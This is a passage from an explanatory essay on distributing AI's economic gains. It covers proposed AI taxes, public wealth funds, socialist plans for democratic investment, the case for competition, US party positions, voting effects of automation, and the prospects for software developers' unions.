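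Some AI companies say they accept higher taxes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the answer will involve "taxes on people like me" and perhaps on AI companies specifically. OpenAI has suggested relying more on taxes on capital, including large capital gains and corporate income. In 2025 Amodei floated a levy of about 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from their models. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level of $17 billion, the levy would raise about $2 billion a year from the company, or $6 per American.

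A government can own shares and pay out part of the return instead of taxing income every year. Alaska has done this with oil money for decades and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI's growth. A fund that owned a tenth of companies worth $5 trillion would have $500 billion. If it paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $59. The fund would need $8.5 trillion to match Alaska's $1,000 at the same payout rate.

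A fund can start small and grow, and American children already get a version of one. Under the 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, this would grow to about $3,400 by age 18, which wouldn't replace a wage.

### Democratic control of investment and AI

Socialist writers object that taxes and dividends leave owners in charge of what to build. In *Beyond Capitalism*, published in New Left Review in 2025, Aaron Benanav proposes an economy that pursues several goals at once. Companies now judge an investment by its profit. Benanav would also count its effect on the environment, its value to the community and the quality of the work.

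In an essay for The Ideas Letter, Leif Weatherby describes a system in which people would have two kinds of money, points for consumption and credits for investment, and could not exchange one for the other. A digital ledger called the Data Matrix would record economic activity and forecast the effects of different plans. Anyone could query it, and a democratic board would govern it.

The separation between points and credits would change who gains from AI. Today, if coding agents save a company $300,000 a year, its owners can spend the money on a yacht. In Benanav's economy, they couldn't buy one with investment credits. Citizens could decide whether to put the freed resources into a clinic, a cleaner factory or better software. A forecast couldn't make that choice for them, because it can't determine how many hours of tedious work a cleaner river is worth.

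Evgeny Morozov objects mainly that Benanav treats technology as something politics can simply direct from above. Morozov thinks capitalism creates new desires and ways of living as well as goods, and that people discover what they value partly by using new tools. He wants workplaces, schools, clinics and cooperatives to run their own AI systems collectively and experiment with them. A hospital's nurses, for example, might decide together what an AI system records about their work and which tasks it takes over.

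Weatherby replies that AI companies already run experiments like Morozov's and make forecasts like Benanav's, and that neither writer explains how to get from the present economy to the one he wants. The gap is serious because the people who own the data centres would lose from the change. Morozov's plan is easier to start because a cooperative can run a downloadable model without waiting for a revolution. But the cooperative would still have to buy chips and sell its products in the existing market, where rivals seeking only profit may undercut it.

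### The case for leaving it to competition

Opponents of intervention argue that competition already spreads the gains more widely than a union can. If software companies undercut each other, everyone who buys software benefits, including pensioners and people without work. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create is the best historical evidence for this view. Taxes on AI could also raise its price and slow its spread to small companies. Contracts like the dockworkers' keep costs up for everyone who buys imported goods.

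Jackson and Kanik's model supports part of this argument. Competition among AI companies produces more output than a monopoly, and the third group of workers gains in line with output without any policy to help them. But a monopolist charges more for AI, so businesses replace fewer workers with it. Competition therefore leaves replaceable workers poorer even though the economy as a whole is richer, unless the government compensates them.

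Lower prices would rarely make up for a lost job or a large pay cut. If a developer's wage falls from $72,000 to $63,000, prices have to fall by 12.5% on average for the new wage to buy as much as the old one did. Households spend little on software, and cheaper code won't lower rent much. The argument that workers gain through lower prices is much stronger for a nurse whose own job is safe and who gets cheaper services.

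According to Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, competition may also be weak, and companies with market power may keep more of the productivity gains. Stopping one company from controlling AI is one of the few measures that supporters of markets and of unions can both back, but it wouldn't settle how an employer and its staff divide what they make with AI.

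### Who supports what

Both main American parties are divided over AI and work. Republican leaders generally want rapid growth with few rules, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to challenge state AI laws. But five months earlier, the Republican-controlled Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on such laws. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often sides with unions, is among those who want more protection for workers.

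Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies and federal agencies report how AI affects their jobs, including layoffs and positions they had decided not to fill. The count of unfilled positions would be especially useful, since young people's employment has fallen mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But employers would decide for themselves which changes AI had caused. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and hardly any employers answered yes in the first year.

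Reporting could help a union tell whether an employer's threat to use AI was real, and it might discourage executives from blaming AI for cuts they wanted anyway. It wouldn't change either side's fallback if negotiations failed.

Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to tax automation and shorten the working week. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, has proposed having AI companies pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure, which would leave employers freer to automate than Sanders's tax would. California's Democratic legislature passed a union-backed bill requiring human oversight when software helps to discipline or dismiss someone, but Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed it in October 2025.

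American and European unions mostly want a say in how employers introduce AI. A major European trade union organization is calling for a law giving workers this right. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects consultation and collective bargaining, but Marciniak points out that it binds governments and EU institutions and doesn't make every company decision grounds for a legal claim.

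Employers have not settled how to share the productivity gains from AI. At a Fortune conference in October 2026, Amanda Poole, head of personnel at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, raised the question of what the company should do if AI made its staff 20% more productive. She asked "What part are we going to take back as a company" and what part it should give back. The company is considering a "well-being quotient" to divide the gain, but Poole said it had not yet found an answer. Burleigh (2026), in *The AI productivity boom has bosses asking what's in it for employees*, also reports that Dropbox has given staff puzzles and memory exercises because it worries that those who rely on AI will think less.

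None of the plans in Burleigh's article is a pay rise, though an employer that wants to keep tired staff may give them some of the time back.

Most Americans don't expect AI to benefit them personally. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 24% of adults thought it would, and 43% thought it would harm them. Of the AI experts Pew surveyed, 76% expected to benefit. The question didn't separate pay from convenience or privacy, so it doesn't measure support for a particular tax or contract. Still, the results suggest that a promise of general prosperity won't satisfy many voters.

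### Whether displaced professionals will change politics

Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, told CNBC in March 2026 that AI would reduce the economic power of humanities-trained voters, who mostly support Democrats, and increase that of working-class voters with vocational training, many of them men. The first group could lose economic power without losing political influence, since a lawyer who loses a job to AI can still vote and may have more time for politics.

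Software developers don't fit Karp's prediction well. They have technical training and most are men, yet their work is among the most exposed to AI. Electricians and builders may gain while data centres are being built, but they also depend on customers with professional incomes. Karp's company sells AI, so he has an interest in presenting it as good for a large group of workers.

Research on earlier automation gives some idea of how people vote when machines threaten their jobs. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 rose more in parts of the United States more exposed to industrial robots. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that people in western Europe whose jobs were more vulnerable to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right.

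Losing status may affect how people vote more than losing a job does. Thomas Kurer followed routine workers in three countries and found that a decline in their social position, more than acute hardship, moved them towards conservative and especially right-wing populist parties. A developer who keeps the same salary but becomes an AI agent's "babysitter" could feel a similar loss of status. If Kurer's result applies to professionals, the political effects of AI could come before mass unemployment, or without it.

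Other evidence suggests a move to the left on economic questions. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found in European surveys that people whose jobs were at greater risk of automation wanted more redistribution, especially if they had higher incomes and so more to lose. Professionals at risk from AI might therefore start to support the taxes and benefits they used to see as being for other people.

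They might also ask for protection only for themselves. Doctors and lawyers have licences, professional associations and lobbying experience, so they can press for rules requiring a qualified human to sign a diagnosis or a contract. Such a rule makes workers in one occupation harder to replace and raises prices for their customers. Most developers have no licence to defend, so they have more reason to want a union or a general policy.

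### Why developers have organized so little

For most of the industry's history, a developer who wanted more money could get it by changing jobs, which made a union less attractive. In the formula, a union that raises the bargaining share from 0.3 to 0.5 gets each worker another fifth of the surplus. When a developer could earn 110 elsewhere and the employer had no AI to fall back on, the surplus was 40 and a union could add 8 to the wage. If other offers drop to 60, the surplus is 90 and the union can add 18.

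Company stock also gave many developers a reason to side with the owners. Some work in the United States on visas tied to their employer, so losing a job in a dispute could mean leaving the country. Software teams are often spread over several countries with different labour laws, which makes a strike hard to organize.

Several of these conditions are changing. Layoffs and weaker hiring have made it harder for workers, especially beginners, to threaten to leave. In June 2026 thousands of employees at Kakao, which runs South Korea's largest messaging service, went on strike for the first time, demanding up to 15% of operating profit for bonuses. The union at Naver, the country's leading search company, is forming a coalition with unions at its affiliates. South Korea has a stronger union tradition than the American technology industry, but staff at these software companies had not been known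 for strikes.

American law leaves room for developers to do the same. It denies supervisors the right to unionize, but it defines a supervisor as someone with authority over other employees, and an AI agent isn't an employee. A developer who directs ten agents and no people should therefore keep the right to join a union, though one promoted to manage a few colleagues as well could lose it.

Developers may not have long to use that right. Once the employer can make 80 with agents alone, the surplus falls from 90 to 10, and the same union can add only 2 to the wage. The best time to organize is after other job offers have become scarce but before the employer can manage without its developers. Developers are probably in that period now at companies where agents still need a lot of supervision.
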